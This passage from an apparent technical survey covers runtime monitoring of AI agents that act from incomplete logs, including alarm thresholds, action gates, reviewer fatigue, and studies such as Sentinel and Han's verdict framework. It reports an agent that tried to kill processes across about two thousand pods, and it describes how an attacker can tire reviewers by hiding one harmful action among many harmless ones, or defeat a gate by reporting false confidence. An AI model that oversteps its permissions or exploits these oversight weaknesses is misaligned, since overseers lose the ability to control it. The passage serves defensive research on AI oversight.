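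Sometimes waiting for certainty means responding too late. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. An agent that can delete a company's production data is more like the malaria case. If failing to stop it would do 5,000 units of harm and a needless termination does 20, termination is justified when the probability of a violation is above about 0.4%, so a possible-violation alarm at 4% is more than enough to justify it. Anthropic describes a case in its own systems in which an agent attempted to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

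Pauses can also be harmful. If the agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping it may leave the data unusable, so C<sub>F</sub> may be much higher than usual. Engineers should decide in advance where the agent can stop safely.

### Checking an action before it happens

The alarms report violations that may already have happened, while a gate checks what a proposed action would do. The gate can therefore hold an outside message after the shell command, even though neither alarm is on. Even after a violation is certain, many actions are still harmless, such as reading a public web page. Whether to let the agent continue with them depends on what else it might do.

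The timing also changes how much harm a response can prevent. Suppose that 40 of the 50 units of harm come from the first message itself. Holding the message could prevent all 50, so it is justified when the probability of a violation is above 2%. Pausing the agent after the message could prevent only 10, so it is justified only above 1/11, or about 9%. At 4%, the company should hold the message but should not pause the agent once the message has been sent.

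Wan and colleagues prove how much protection such a gate gives over a whole run. The probability of a violation is at most

Γ + ∑ε<sub>t</sub> + η,

where Γ is an upper limit on the probability that the gate's set of possible states ever omits the actual one. Each ε<sub>t</sub> limits the probability that, at step t, the gate allows an action that is not safe in every state of its set. The last term, η, covers the remaining risk in the safety case, including the risk that the fallback fails. If the gate checks every state by a fixed calculation, each ε<sub>t</sub> is zero.

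The limit applies whichever program proposes the actions, even one designed to defeat the gate, as long as every action has to pass through the gate. The company can therefore replace the agent's language model without redoing the safety case. Wan and colleagues warn that exempting proposals in which the model reports high confidence would destroy this guarantee, because a hostile program could always report it.

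### When people stop reading alarms

Each question put to a person makes the next one less effective. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its own product. Even so, the decline within sessions is a reason to limit the number of questions.

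Inattention changes the cost rule. If a reviewer catches only a fraction c of real violations, asking prevents an expected loss of only pcC<sub>M</sub>, and the threshold becomes

C<sub>F</sub> / (C<sub>F</sub> + cC<sub>M</sub>).

With the costs in the running example, a perfect reviewer is worth asking when the probability of a violation, p, is above 2%. The threshold rises to about 13% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of violations, and to about 29% if the reviewer catches 5%. A tired reviewer is therefore not worth asking after the message, when p is 4%, but is worth asking after the vault's log arrives. A program should fetch the log first, so that the reviewer sees 100 cases instead of 1,000.

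*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect using 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents. The penalty for letting through an action that should have been blocked was 50 times that for an unnecessary question, the same ratio as for a pause in the running example. With a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything. Turan then assumed that the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes steadily less reliable after that. Asking about every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when asking about 64% of actions. With other assumptions about when fatigue begins, it was best to ask about between 64% and 72% of actions. No human reviewers took part, so the simulation supports the general pattern better than the exact percentages.

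An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that asked about 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that asked about 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to tire reviewers. It cites a Microsoft proposal to send people only actions that are uncertain or could have serious effects.

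People also need alarms they can understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. A possible-violation alarm could show which unsafe states remain and which record would rule them out. "The agent may have read the secret, and no approval is on record" is more useful than "possible violation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval.

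### Adding probabilities to the belief set

So far, the probabilities in the running example have come from a simple multiplication. A hidden Markov model lets a monitor calculate them after every entry. It has the same kinds of states and steps as before, with three additions: the probability of each initial state, the probability P(s, s′) that the system moves from state s to state s′, and the probability O(s′, o) that a system in state s′ produces observation o. According to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026), Stoller and colleagues wrote one of the oldest papers on monitoring with partial observations, which used these models to fill gaps in the record when a monitor recorded only some events to save computing time.

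The monitor updates its probabilities by filtering. If b<sub>k−1</sub>(s) is the probability of state s after k − 1 entries, then after the next entry o<sub>k</sub>

b<sub>k</sub>(s′) = (1/N) ∑<sub>s</sub> b<sub>k−1</sub>(s) P(s, s′) O(s′, o<sub>k</sub>).

The monitor predicts where each state may lead, weights each result by how likely the entry is given that result, and divides by N so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the system can take unseen steps between entries, P must include their effects. The belief set contains exactly the states with probabilities above zero.

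After the shell command in the running example, the probabilities are 36% for (0,0,0), 54% for (0,1,0), 4% for (1,0,0) and 6% for (1,1,0). The message turns (1,0,0) into (1,0,1), which also has a probability of 4%. The vault's log then rules out the states in which the agent has not read the secret. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their total of 10% gives 40% for (1,0,1), which is a violation, and 60% for (1,1,0). A late approval may turn (1,0,1) into (1,1,1), but both are unsafe, so p stays at 40%.

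This calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to send the message in all four states. If it were three times as likely to send it with approval as without, the message would be evidence of approval. The probability of a violation would then fall from 4% to 1.8%, just below the threshold for a pause. But that ratio would come from runs in which the agent usually followed the rule, and it would be misleading if the agent had stopped doing so.

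*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) compares sets and probabilities using the example of an aircraft about to land while a vehicle moves near the runway. After three sensor readings, the set of possible states still contains a dangerous one. If the vehicle follows one fixed pattern of behaviour, filtering gives that state a probability of only 0.0001. A monitor that uses sets cannot distinguish this unlikely danger from a likely one.

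If nobody knows how likely the driver is to wait or cross, the monitor has to consider every possible pattern of choices and report the highest risk. Junges and colleagues prove that the number of probability distributions it has to track can grow exponentially with the size of the model. They avoid this by analysing the whole log at once, which takes polynomial time but needs more memory as the log grows. They also show that a monitor cannot safely reduce computation by discarding small probabilities. In one example, it drops a state with probability 1/4, and the next observation is possible only from that state. The error this causes in the estimated risk has no upper bound.

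### Monitors with verified risk thresholds

A company may not want its monitor to calculate probabilities during the run. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) calculates them beforehand and builds a finite automaton that only has to follow the observations. The paper defines the risk of a trace as the expected danger of the current state, given the observations. The monitor must raise an alarm if the risk is above an upper threshold and must not raise one if it is below a lower threshold. If the risk is between the two, the trace is inconclusive and the monitor may do either.

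In one example, a car's sensor recognises a dry road but cannot tell ice from having left the road. After a dry reading and then an icy one, the probability that the car has left the road is 10%. After a second icy reading, it is 13/22, or about 59%. A monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for a single threshold of 25% and traces of up to three readings.

A learning algorithm proposes an automaton, and a verifier searches for a trace on which it gives the wrong answer. The algorithm corrects each mistake until the verifier finds none. The resulting monitors were correct on as many as 10<sup>22</sup> possible traces, too many to test one by one. Van der Maas and Junges also learned monitors using up to 100,000 random traces in place of the verifier. These monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. When risks between 0.1 and 0.35 counted as inconclusive,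 the verified method produced monitors two to five times smaller.

The guarantee covers only traces up to a chosen length and assumes that the hidden Markov model is correct. Verification also becomes slow as traces get longer. For one model with only three states, it took at most a second for traces of up to 10 observations and about 21 minutes for traces of up to 25. An agent's log may contain thousands of entries, so the method would need a much faster verifier or a way to divide the log into short tasks.

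### Allowing for uncertain probabilities

The probabilities in a model usually come from a limited number of past runs. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) replace each transition probability with an interval. Their monitor calculates the risk under every model that fits the intervals and reports the highest. If the true model is one of them, the monitor is cautious, which is their term for never reporting a lower risk than the true model would give.

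In the running example, suppose the chance that the command read the secret is between 5% and 20%, and the chance that approval was missing is between 30% and 60%. The risk after the message is between 1.5% and 12%, and a cautious monitor uses 12%. If both chances could be anything from 0 to 1, the highest risk would be 100%, and the monitor would respond as it does to a possible-violation alarm. Data narrow the intervals and reduce the number of alarms.

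The method starts with very wide intervals and narrows them using simulated runs. It then measures the gap between the highest and lowest risks for sample traces, and runs more simulations around the traces with the widest gaps. In one benchmark, this produced an equally good monitor after exploring about two-thirds as many states as learning without this step.

Skurka and colleagues tested the monitors on simulated aircraft landings, robots that try to avoid each other, and a board game. In one of the robot benchmarks, an ordinary hidden Markov model learned from data underestimated the risk for almost half the traces, while the cautious monitor almost always overestimated it. Across the benchmarks, the cautious monitor usually missed fewer dangerous traces than a monitor with the true model would, while raising only a modest number of false alarms. The main exception was a version of the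 board game in which the researchers withheld some of the system's variables. The proof that the monitor is cautious does not cover that case, because the learned model has the wrong states.

The run on the largest benchmark, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours. On the next largest, every method's risk estimates were far from the true model's. In another test, the cautious monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for an ordinary hidden Markov model. That is fast enough for most tool calls, but the results on the two largest benchmarks suggest that learning a model of a whole agent and its computer would be difficult.

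### Choosing between sets and probabilities

Belief sets don't require estimates of how often an agent reads a secret or acts without approval. Their guarantees cover every run that the model allows, even if the agent or an attacker chooses the worst action at every step. Probabilities estimated from past runs, like learned invariants, may become inaccurate when the agent changes or reads a web page with hidden instructions. Statistical calibration usually has the same weakness.

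Probabilities can prevent many useless alarms. If the chance that the shell command read the secret were 1% instead of 10%, the possible-violation alarm would still sound in all 1,000 runs, but only four would contain violations. The total loss would be 996 units if the agent were paused every time and 200 if the alarms were ignored. The belief set contains the same four states at either probability, so a monitor that uses only the set cannot distinguish the two cases.

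A combined method keeps a set that contains the actual state with a known probability. Wan and colleagues allow this but warn that combining separate estimates lowers the probability that all of them are right. If a monitor has a range for each of 13 independent variables and each range is right 95% of the time, all 13 are right only about 51% of the time.

For an agent that may try to evade the monitor, probabilities are best used to decide which alarms people examine first and whether to impose a pause that causes little disruption. A low probability of a violation should not be grounds for releasing an action that could cause severe, irreversible harm, because the estimate may reflect how the agent behaved before something changed. The decision to hold such an action should be based on the belief set.

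## Trials on simulated systems, robots and production software

How often a monitor can be certain of a violation depends on how much of the system it can observe. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, measured this by varying the number of cameras in a simulated building with robots. In other trials, researchers hid faults, exact times, sensor readings or parts of a log. All of these monitors must reach a verdict from an incomplete record, though not all of them keep a belief set.

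### Robots in corridors without cameras

In Criado and Such's simulation, robots move between offices, and no robot may enter an office that another robot occupies. The monitor detects only moves through corridors with cameras. It also has a plan of the building and each robot's starting position.

In one example, a robot must not enter an office that was occupied when the step began. Robots 1, 2 and 3 start in offices A, D and E, and all move at once. A camera sees robot 1 leave for office B, but the other two move into office A unseen. At the next step, a camera sees robot 3 leaving office A, so it must have gone there from E. That broke the rule, because robot 1 was in office A when the first step began. Robot 2 could only have gone to A or E, and both were occupied, so it broke the rule either way. Criado and Such call robot 3's violation "identified", because the monitor can work out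 the exact move, and robot 2's "discovered", because it cannot.

Two methods can fill in the missing moves. Full reconstruction lists every combination of moves the unseen robots could have made, and keeps only the moves that appear in all of them. In the example there are two combinations. Robot 3 makes the same move in both, but robot 2 does not, so the method finds only robot 3's violation. Approximate reconstruction lists each robot's possible moves separately. If a robot has only one possible move, it must have made that move, and if all its possible moves are forbidden, it must have broken the rule. This method finds both violations. A certain-violation alarm for each robot would also find both, because robot 2 breaks the rule in both combinations.

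Neither method carries a belief set from one step to the next. The monitor keeps a list of facts it has established and treats everything else as unknown. This avoids false alarms, but the monitor can lose links between the robots' positions, as can the monitor described earlier that stores each variable separately.

Criado and Such ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 100 times. The large-scale runs had up to 500 offices and 250 robots. Full reconstruction was too slow for most of these, so they tested it only in buildings with up to 10 offices and 5 robots. The table gives the share of violations that each monitor detected.

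| Corridors with cameras | Large scale: seen moves only | Large scale: approximate | Small scale: seen moves only | Small scale: full | Small scale: approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% | 16% | 32% | 38% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% | 32% | 68% | 72% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% | 56% | 88% | 91% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% | 76% | 99% | 99% |

Reconstruction roughly doubled the detection rate when cameras covered 20% of the corridors. In the large-scale runs, 9 of the 23 percentage points came from violations where the monitor could not determine which move the robot had made. The approximate method did slightly better than the full one in small buildings only because it also counts these violations.

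Even so, the monitor missed 77% of violations in the large-scale runs with 20% coverage. It reports only violations it can prove, so the trial does not show how often a possible-violation alarm would have sounded. The robots also chose their moves at random. A robot planning to break the rule could have used the corridors without cameras, which would have lowered the detection rate.

### Hidden faults and uncertain times

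Four years later, Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta's assumption-based monitor did carry all the possible states from one entry to the next. The 2024 extension to real-time rules adds clocks to the state. A clock can have infinitely many values, so Cimatti and colleagues store the values in zones. A zone is a set of limits on clocks and on the differences between them, such as "this task has been running for between 7 and 9 time units". The belief set becomes a list of pairs, each with a position in the model and a zone.

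One trial used a conveyor belt that carries items between stations. Processing an item normally takes 8 to 10 time units, or 7 to 9 after a permanent fault. The monitor cannot observe the fault, and it receives the time of each start, stop and move only as an interval two units wide.

The paper works through a run in which the first item starts at time 1 and stops between times 8 and 10, which fits both a healthy belt and a faulty one. The second item starts between times 10 and 12 and stops between 16 and 18. Taken alone, these times also fit a healthy belt, because the item could have started at 10 and stopped at 18. But on a healthy belt the first item could not have stopped before time 9, so the second could not have started before 11 or stopped before 19. The belt must therefore be faulty, which a monitor that checked each item separately would have missed.

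Cimatti and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of a faulty belt. In 93 of them, the monitor detected the fault after two observations. Most detections came fairly early, and the slowest took 77 observations. The researchers generated every run from the same model that the monitor used, so the trial did not test what would happen if, for example, a worn motor made healthy processing faster than the model allows.

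A second trial measured the time per verdict. The system produced a chain of 100 events, spaced 50 to 100 time units apart, and the monitor could not see 40 of them, in two blocks of 20. Each verdict took 5 to 116 microseconds, with an average of 25. The time rose steadily through each hidden block, as the number of possible states grew, and dropped when a visible event arrived. With 5,000 hidden events in a row, the slowest verdict took 32 milliseconds.

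The timing assumption improved forecasts on the same kind of chain. The rule required the tenth event to come within 675 time units of the first. In 1,000 random runs, the monitor reached a verdict before the tenth event 522 times with the assumption and 33 times without it.

### Gaps left by switching the monitor off

Monitoring itself sometimes causes the gaps, because engineers record only some events to avoid slowing the program down. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) examines how this affects the verdict. For example, if every *a* must eventually be followed by a *c*, a log of *a b c* repeated three times satisfies the rule, but the program may have produced another *a* after the last *c* while the monitor was off.

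The monitor uses a hidden Markov model to track the probability of each combination of program state and automaton state, where the automaton checks the rule. For a gap, it averages over the events that could have occurred, weighted by their probabilities. If the length of the gap is unknown, it also averages over possible lengths. If nobody recorded where the gaps are, the monitor allows for a possible gap after every entry.

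The trial used a software model of a Mars rover with two instruments. Operators on the ground send commands, and a log records when the rover passes each command to an instrument and whether the command succeeds or fails. Every command must succeed without failing first. In the paper's example model, an instrument that has received a command has a 93% chance of reaching the state in which it reports a result, and 97% of those results are successes. If the monitor misses exactly one event at this point, it calculates a probability of about 90% that the event was a success.

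Stoller and colleagues found that the estimated probabilities were accurate, and much more accurate than the verdicts of a monitor that ignored the gaps. They simulated the sampling on a model of the mission software, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a real rover. A violation is also possible even when the probability of success is high, so this monitor offers neither of the guarantees that a belief set provides.

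Later work by Kalajdzic (2013) tried to reduce the uncertainty as well as measure it. It built on a technique that switches monitoring on and off to keep the slowdown within a fixed limit. According to *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, Kalajdzic's method sometimes checks part of the program's state when a gap in monitoring ends, which adds little overhead.

The 2026 paper describes another rover scenario, in which one observation can resolve the uncertainty left by a lost message. Ground control sends the rover a message every 30 minutes. While the rover is working on its own, 90% of the messages are pings, and the rest tell it to stop or to change speed. If one message is lost, the rover could be in any of four modes. But ground control sends pings only to a rover that is working on its own, so if the next message is a ping, only one mode remains possible.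 The rover could also ask nearby rovers what they received.

### Monitors that choose what to observe

Ferrando and Malvone studied observations that arrive but are ambiguous. In their simulation, a rover inspects barrels, and its monitor may be unable to distinguish a cut from a rust stain, or to tell gamma, alpha and beta radiation apart. They published the journal version in March 2026.

In the test run, the rover found a cut and gamma radiation at the first barrel and again at the second, then headed back to base. One rule forbids it to return unless there is gamma radiation. An ordinary monitor, which treats a missing reading as "no gamma radiation", reported a violation that had not happened. It also reported that the rover had satisfied another rule, about moving on from a barrel without a cut, although the barrel had one. The new monitor reported "unknown" for both rules.

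This monitor does not keep a belief set, and it ignores some information that a belief set could use. In the paper's definitions, the reading for cuts and stains disappears only if exactly one of them is present. When the reading disappears, a belief set could contain two possibilities, a cut without a stain or a stain without a cut, and a later observation might rule one out.

Ferrando and Malvone then gave the monitor a budget of 3 units for better observations. Distinguishing cuts from stains used 2 units, and distinguishing the types of radiation used 3. The monitor estimates how useful each distinction is for the rule and selects the best combination within the budget. One version makes this choice once, and another repeats it every two entries.

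One trial tested both versions on a rule that the rover breaks only if a barrel has a cut and a barrel emits gamma radiation. The version that chose once could confirm only one of these conditions. The other version looked for radiation first and then for cuts, and proved the violation, which it would have missed in the opposite order. Its success was partly luck, because the two distinctions had the same estimated value and the monitor chose radiation first only because it breaks ties in favor of the larger group of readings.

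A larger test on random rules and random logs suggests that choosing carefully usually helps only a little. Over a million verdicts, the best way of estimating usefulness reduced the share of "undefined" verdicts from 3.0% to 1.7%. Under every method, between 46% and 48% of verdicts were inconclusive.

In 2025, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone extended this to several monitors that can exchange information, in *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*. Their example is a smart home with one monitor in the kitchen, one for motion sensors and one in the laundry room. One rule is that the gas valve must never be open while the residents are asleep. The kitchen monitor can observe the valve but not the residents, whom the motion monitor can observe. The motion monitor also has a rule of its own that depends on the coffee machine, which it cannot observe.

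A coordinating program looks for exchanges in which each monitor gives one fact and receives another. Sharing a fact carries a penalty of one unit, and the monitors renegotiate after a fixed number of entries. In one log, the kitchen monitor could not establish alone that the valve was open while the residents slept, but it reported the violation after an exchange. On 10,000 random rules, monitors that traded avoided an "undefined" verdict 9,020 times, compared with 5,760 for monitors that did not trade. These counts only separate defined verdicts from undefined ones, so they do not show how often trading settled whether a rule had been broken.

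Catta and colleagues prove that if the monitors pass on correct information, any definite verdict reached this way matches the verdict of a monitor that sees everything. They chose to have monitors trade information rather than share all of it because full sharing can overload a network or expose private data. For a company that owns both its mail log and its vault log, combining the logs would usually be simpler. A monitor with no useful information to trade receives none, even if it is the only one that could detect a leak.

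### Checking program logs against a specification

*Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) presents the method closest to industrial use. It checks logs of a running program against a specification written in TLA+, a formal language in which engineers describe a system's states and permitted steps. A model checker can test the specification itself, but the program may still differ from it.

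Developers add commands to the program that record changes to the specification's variables. They may leave some variables out, for example because the values are encrypted or too large. Let S be the set of finite runs that the specification allows, and T the set of runs that fit the log, with any values at all for the unrecorded variables. The log passes if

S ∩ T ≠ ∅,

so a single permitted run that fits is enough. Requiring every run in T to be permitted would be too strict, because T includes runs with absurd values for the missing variables.

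The model checker TLC searches for a run that matches the log, one entry at a time. Several states may match an entry, and some of them cannot lead to a match for the rest of the log. The states that match the log so far form a belief set, and the log fails the check if this set becomes empty.

In the running example, suppose the specification contains only runs in which the agent obeys the rule. After the shell command, all four combinations of r and a are possible. The message rules out the combination in which the agent has read the secret without approval. The vault's log leaves only the combination with both the read and the approval, and the register's entry, the fourth, empties the set exactly when the certain-violation alarm would sound. But a mistake in the specification or the log could also empty the set, and the checker cannot distinguish such a mistake from a leak. It also has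 no equivalent of the possible-violation alarm, so it would pass the log after the second entry. It works on finished logs, when it is too late to stop anything.

Cirstea and colleagues found discrepancies between the program and the specification in every distributed program they tried. Some were serious bugs that ordinary quality checks had missed. Others can arise because the program does in one step what the specification does in several, and engineers then have to adjust the logging or the specification. Leaving more variables out of the log slows the search and weakens the test, since the checker may find values for them that hide a real error.

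Microsoft uses this approach on the Confidential Consortium Framework, an open-source platform that runs its Azure Confidential Ledger service. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, linked a TLA+ specification to the platform's C++ code. They focused on the protocol that keeps the servers in agreement and on the guarantees clients have when they read data. They found six subtle bugs in the design and code before any could affect customers. The checks now run automatically as developers change the code.

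This is the strongest practical result of these trials, because the software was real and the bugs were not planted. However, Howard and colleagues combined log checking with model checking and automated tests, so log checking may not have found all six bugs. Their specification also describes a protocol that engineers designed, and no comparable description exists of everything a language-model agent may properly do.

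### How fast the possibilities grow

Long gaps do little harm if the model leaves few choices. In the chain of 100 events, each hidden event could only be followed by the next one, so only the timing was uncertain. Hidden choices take much more computation. Five unseen robots with nine possible moves each have 59,049 combinations of moves. Approximate reconstruction considers only 45 moves, so it could handle hundreds of robots.

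This shortcut barely reduces detection when the robots act independently. In small buildings with cameras in 40% of the corridors, the approximate method identified the exact move in 67% of violations and the full method in 68%. Criado and Such also generated random scenarios in which some actions were possible only if another agent did something at the same time. With 40% of actions observed in these scenarios, the full method detected 56% of violations and the approximate method 45%. A monitor for several AI agents that share files would also miss more violations if it tracked each agent separately.

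Cimatti and colleagues tested hidden choices with jobs that share two machines. The monitor sees when each job finishes, but not when it started or which machine it used. The number of pairs in the belief set grew slowly, while the model and the time per verdict grew quickly:

| Jobs | Positions in the model | Most pairs in the belief set | Slowest verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 15 | 0.3 ms |
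| 5 | 352 | 27 | 2.8 ms |
| 7 | 2,368 | 39 | 38 ms |
| 9 | 14,336 | 51 | 1,295 ms |

A small belief set therefore does not guarantee a fast monitor. In this test, the monitor also received the exact time each job finished. In general, the number of zones can grow exponentially with the number of observations, even if nothing is hidden.

### Which missing observations do the most harm

Gaps are most misleading when the monitor does not mark them. In the nuclear facility, an unmarked gap led the ordinary monitor to report a violation by a rover that had obeyed the rule. A monitor that marks the gap may give a less certain verdict, but it avoids this error.

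When the monitor recognises a gap in its observations, how well it can detect violations there depends on how many different things could have happened in the gap. Criado and Such varied the number of corridors between offices and chose the number of cameras at random. With about one corridor per office, approximate reconstruction detected 98% of violations in the large-scale runs, compared with 51% for a monitor that used only the moves it saw. When every office was connected to every other, the figures were 56% and 42%. A script written by an AI agent could also do many different things in a gap, which is another reason to limit what scripts can do.

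Detection also depends on whether the hidden event has lasting effects. The fault in the conveyor belt was permanent, so every later item gave the monitor another chance to detect it, even with imprecise times. But reading a secret file or approving a message happens once and may affect nothing that the monitor sees later. A company that can log only a few more things should start with events like these.

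## Tests and incidents with language-model agents

Agent logs often leave out secret reads and approvals, and researchers who monitor language-model agents lack an exact model of what an agent may do. Some therefore define their verdicts by all the runs that fit the log, without listing them. Others replace the belief set with something easier to compute, such as a probability learned from past runs.

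### Verdicts that depend on the surviving records

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) contains the closest match to the two alarms. It examines the rules by which a team of agents shares information. These rules cover which agent receives what, which reports count, how the team keeps shared information up to date, and how a decision becomes an action.

In one example, the team must choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA with a weight of 2 each. Two more support DELTA with a weight of 3 each, but both copy the same news story, and the team's rule counts such copies only once, so BETA should win by 4 to 3. In one run, the step that admits reports counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The agent that made the final decision noticed the copies and correctly answered BETA. The run had broken the rule, but its public transcript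 could also have come from a run that followed it.

Let E be the available records, and let W(E) be the set of all complete runs that could have produced them. A violation is

- supported, if every run in W(E) breaks the rule;
- ruled out, if no run in W(E) breaks it;
- unknown, in all other cases.

The certain-violation alarm corresponds to the verdict "supported", and the possible-violation alarm to "supported" or "unknown". W(E) contains whole runs, while a belief set contains only their final states. The verdicts still agree if the state records past violations. If the records contradict each other or come from the wrong source, Han's method reports an invalid measurement, much as a monitor reports an empty belief set.

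Han does not count a missing record as evidence that nothing happened. Only a log known to be complete can show that an agent did not receive a message. In the running example, the register can prove that there was no approval only if it lists every approval, including those given in the chat application.

Han also works out how deleting some records and leaving the rest unchanged affects the verdict. Deleting records can only add to the set of possible runs, so W(E) ⊆ W(E′), where E′ is the set of remaining records. If every run in the larger set breaks the rule, so does every run in the smaller one. Deleting records can therefore turn a definite verdict into "unknown", but it can never turn "supported" into "ruled out" or the reverse. If a few of the records are enough to prove the verdict, deleting any of the others does not change it. Researchers can use both facts to test any program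 that diagnoses violations, even if they cannot see how it reaches its verdicts.

To know for certain which runs broke a rule, Han replayed each run up to the step where the rule applies and continued it in three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. With 72 tasks on each of four agent frameworks, this produced 288 runs with a broken rule and 576 without. Han's own program classified every run correctly, but it read records that the benchmark had written, so this shows only that the program follows the definitions.

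The team still gave the correct answer in 43 of the 72 runs that broke the rule about which reports count. That number rose to 58 when the models could write longer outputs. A company that investigates only failed tasks would miss these violations.

Han then asked a language model to find the violations. It identified 26% of the broken rules from the agents' public outputs and 63% from the frameworks' internal records. In another test, with 1,536 sets of records, the model found all 192 violations that the full records proved and raised no alarm in the 192 cases where the full records ruled out a violation. However, when Han deleted the decisive records, the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the correct verdict was "unknown". It also reversed its verdict in 138 of 1,152 comparisons, although the proof shows that a correct diagnosis can never do so.

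A prompt that explained the three verdicts reduced unjustified certainty to 53 of 533 cases and eliminated the reversals. But the model returned usable output for only 78% of the record sets, below Han's preset standard, so the comparison is inconclusive. The improvement also carried over only partly to a system written by other developers. There the model always answered "unknown" when the decisive record was missing, but it changed its verdict in 15 of 28 cases after Han deleted only irrelevant records. It did this in none of the 287 comparable benchmark cases.

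Han also examined 156 published runs from a collection called TraceElephant. The records did not prove a violation in any run. They ruled out only a narrow kind of delivery failure in nine runs and were inconclusive in the other 147. A monitor with exact belief sets would also give inconclusive results on logs like these.

Han's program gives all its verdicts after the run has ended. It uses a separate check for each kind of rule and does not list the runs in W(E). The definition would also apply to an unfinished log, but the study does not test it as a live alarm.

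### Facts that the agent cannot see

Sometimes the monitor has the information that the agent is missing. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, a staffing plan with pay guidance, may be read only by the personnel department and managers. The personnel department has put it there temporarily, and neither the file's name nor the folder listing reveals the restriction. Wu and Gong call this a policy-invisible violation, meaning an action that the user requested and that looks appropriate but breaks a rule because of a fact the agent cannot see.

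Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted 60 risky tasks and 60 similar but harmless ones. Each model broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the risky tasks. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced violations from 95% to 41%, although the models still had no way to look up which files and people the rules applied to. The prompt also told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably increased violations.

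Wu and Gong's monitor, Sentinel, has a graph of the company's people, documents and projects, including details hidden from the agent. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies the action's effects to a copy of the graph and checks seven conditions. For example, an agent might read an overview written for partners and an internal financial report, then propose sending a summary of both to an outside partner. Sentinel adds a link from each document to the recipient in the copy. The report may not go to partners, so Sentinel blocks the message. Like the rule in the running example, this check depends on what the agent has read, not on what the message contains.

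Wu and Gong call the seven conditions invariants, but these conditions describe what the company permits, while coupling invariants describe how the system behaves. A monitor that used the seven conditions to rule out states would discard the violations it is meant to detect.

If the graph lacks a fact needed to check a condition, the result is "indeterminate" and Sentinel prompts the user for clarification. This resembles a response to a possible-violation alarm. But Sentinel keeps a single graph rather than a set of possible graphs, so it cannot keep several explanations and rule some out as later entries arrive.

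Human reviewers found 304 violations in 599 runs. Sentinel blocked 267 of them (88%), while a simple filter that read only the visible text caught 40%. Sentinel also raised five false alarms, which came from requests for part of a folder, internal summaries of important material, and confusion over which lawyer or other contact the user meant.

Sentinel missed 37 violations, 24 of them in the risky tasks. Most of the 24 involved important items that the agent should not have forwarded or deleted, or information it had gathered over a long session. The other 13 came from supposedly harmless tasks in which the agent did something the conditions did not cover. In ten of the 24 risky-task misses, Sentinel asked for clarification, which Wu and Gong counted as a miss because asking did not block the action. If those questions count as possible-violation alarms, at most 27 misses remain.

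All these errors occurred even though the graph contained every relevant fact. Wu and Gong prove that Sentinel makes no errors if its graph is complete and its conditions express the policy exactly, so the errors came from the conditions. In a separate test, they removed people and documents from the graph at random. Sentinel blocked every violation with the full graph, 87% on average with 90% of the graph, and 52% with half of it. It raised no false alarms at any level. With less information, the certain-violation alarm likewise misses more violations but still raises no false alarms, whereas a possible-violation alarm would sound more often.

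Wu and Gong applied Sentinel to completed runs. Each check takes less than a millisecond, so Sentinel could also run before every action. But it examines only tool calls, so it would not detect a secret in the agent's written reply to the user.

### Warnings learned from past runs

Han and Wu and Gong rely on engineers to write down the relevant rules and facts in detail. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from past runs what usually precedes a violation, and uses this to predict violations before they happen. Its monitor describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit.

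The monitor builds a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

(n<sub>ij</sub> + 1) / (n<sub>i</sub> + k<sub>i</sub>),

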